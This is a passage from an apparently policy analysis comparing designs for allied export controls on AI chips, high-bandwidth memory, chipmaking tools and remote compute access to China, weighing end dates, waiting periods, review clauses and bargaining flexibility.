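A durable control can outlive its purpose. Chatham House argues that algorithms are eroding the value of hardware limits, which implies that the purpose may fade within years, and officials rarely give up powers voluntarily. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* criticises the Biden administration for repeatedly widening its controls to stop evasion. It is equally critical of the Trump administration's reversals, including a licence requirement for chip-design software that lasted from May to July 2025.

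ITIF proposes a fixed waiting period of 6 or 12 months before American companies accept Chinese orders for a new chip. The rule would stay in place while the restriction on each chip expired automatically, so nobody would have to update a threshold or win a renewal vote. Nvidia would also have no reason to design weaker chips for China. If leading chips doubled in performance every two years, China could buy chips with 84% of the leading performance after a 6-month wait, or 71% after 12 months. Such short waits suit ITIF's aim of keeping China dependent on American chips, but they would hardly limit China's computing power. A wait of three and a half years would keep Chinese buyers at about 30% of the leading performance, as in the scenario. Officials would still have to decide when a modified chip counted as new.

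The waiting period shows that a control can last without its terms becoming fixed. Design E's review clause answers the critics less well, because no record shows that such reviews reliably end controls. On this point the critics are right about design C and partly right about design E.

Another objection is that Design E would make it harder for the United States to bargain with China. CSIS raises the same concern about a statutory mandate, warning that it would limit the administration's flexibility while it tries to keep economic relations with Beijing calm. If an allied baseline with 12 months' notice had included the rule on majority-owned affiliates, the United States could not have suspended the rule within weeks in exchange for Chinese minerals.

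A clause allowing each member to suspend the controls once every two years, for up to six months, after which they would resume automatically, would restore some flexibility but weaken the controls. The allies might reasonably refuse it, because they would have given up sales for a restriction that Washington could still trade away. Limiting American discretion is one of the main reasons they would want a common text. Chatham House argues that allies need a consistent position from Washington, since each change disrupts industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The loss of flexibility is therefore a sound objection for an American president but a much weaker one for the other four governments.

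A larger deal with China over AI would depend on whether China believed it would get relief from the controls. In the earlier model, if five states each favoured removal with probability 0.9, they would agree unanimously only 59% of the time, but at least four of them would agree 92% of the time. The critics are therefore right to prefer majority removal, which design E as defined here includes, to the reverse veto.

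Controls may also make such a deal easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that concentrating computing power, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part in monitoring. They do not discuss how an agreement should end. The advantage assumes that China would join after years of restriction, which nobody has tested.

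Critics also say that durability deters allies from joining. Koremenos's and Fearon's work on limited terms supports this. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act seems to support it too, though the Dutch object mainly to who decides. They have kept the licensing of older ASML machines that they took over in 2024. An agreement that leaves licences with national officials and lets members leave after notice should therefore be easier to join than design C. No government has received such an offer, so we don't know how much easier.

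Design E still has two practical problems. CSIS reports that BIS has reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost long-serving officials who had negotiated earlier deals. Yearly joint updates would need those people. If Congress writes its own thresholds into the AI OVERWATCH Act, American officials may also lack the power to adopt some of the shared thresholds.

Design E still looks like the best of the designs that the supplier states might adopt, though this is an inference. Judging by the scenario, it would be a modest improvement on present arrangements.

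### Chips, memory, tools and remote access

The case for an end date depends partly on how much harm a short lapse would do, which varies greatly between kinds of hardware.

| Item | How often the limit needs changing | What a lapse leaves behind | Governments that matter most | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Every year or two | Chips that fall behind quickly | United States, Taiwan | E, with yearly updates |
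| High-bandwidth memory | Rarely, at the present US limit | Memory that ages with its chips | South Korea, United States | E, between two states |
| Chipmaking tools | Rarely | Machines that work for decades | Netherlands, Japan, United States | E, with longer notice and no end date |
| Remote access | Every year or two | Trained models | United States and any country with large data centres | National rules with an end date |

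Belfield notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated. If leading chips double in performance every two years, one bought during a lapse has a quarter of the leading chip's performance four years later. An expiring chip control is therefore a tolerable risk. Updating the control every year matters more than preventing it from expiring, since companies can design chips that avoid an old limit within weeks.

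A lapse is much more serious for tools, because factories keep using any machines they buy during it. The stockpiles make an early exit damaging too. If CXMT and YMTC have enough machines for three years of expansion, a sales ban would start to slow them only in year four. A supplier that left at the end of year two, as under design E in the scenario, would end the ban before it had any effect. Notice of 24 months or more would suit tools better, although it might deter a government from joining.

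Restricting servicing works faster. IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's Roger Dassen said a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. Permanent agreement is hardest to reach on a measure that costs one ally's main exporter that much. The allies could give a servicing ban an end date and leave the licence requirement for new machines open-ended.

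Controls on high-bandwidth memory need agreement from the fewest governments. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the memory sold outside China, so Washington and Seoul could agree on a common baseline by themselves. BIS set its limit at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every generation then in production exceeded that limit, so it also covers better memory.

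By contrast, the cost to the allies of controls on tools for Chinese memory factories changes with the memory market, which is a good reason to review these controls every year. CSIS says that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that cutting CXMT and YMTC off from ASML would put more pressure on prices.

Nobody can stockpile rented computing power. If a control on remote access lapsed for six months, Chinese companies would lose the service again when the control returned, but they would keep any models they had trained in the meantime. The American rule is only weeks old, so officials have little idea how well it works. An end date would force them to find out. A single executive has also reliably renewed dated controls before.

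The five supplier states could not fully control chip rental, since a provider in any country with enough chips can rent them out. Chatham House suggests adding checks on cloud users and limits on how much they can run, but warns that national rules would leave gaps between jurisdictions. Scher and Thiergart write that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so a Chinese company might rent capacity from several providers and stay under the limit at each. Attaching conditions to the export licence for the chips would cover more providers than asking every host country to pass its own rule.
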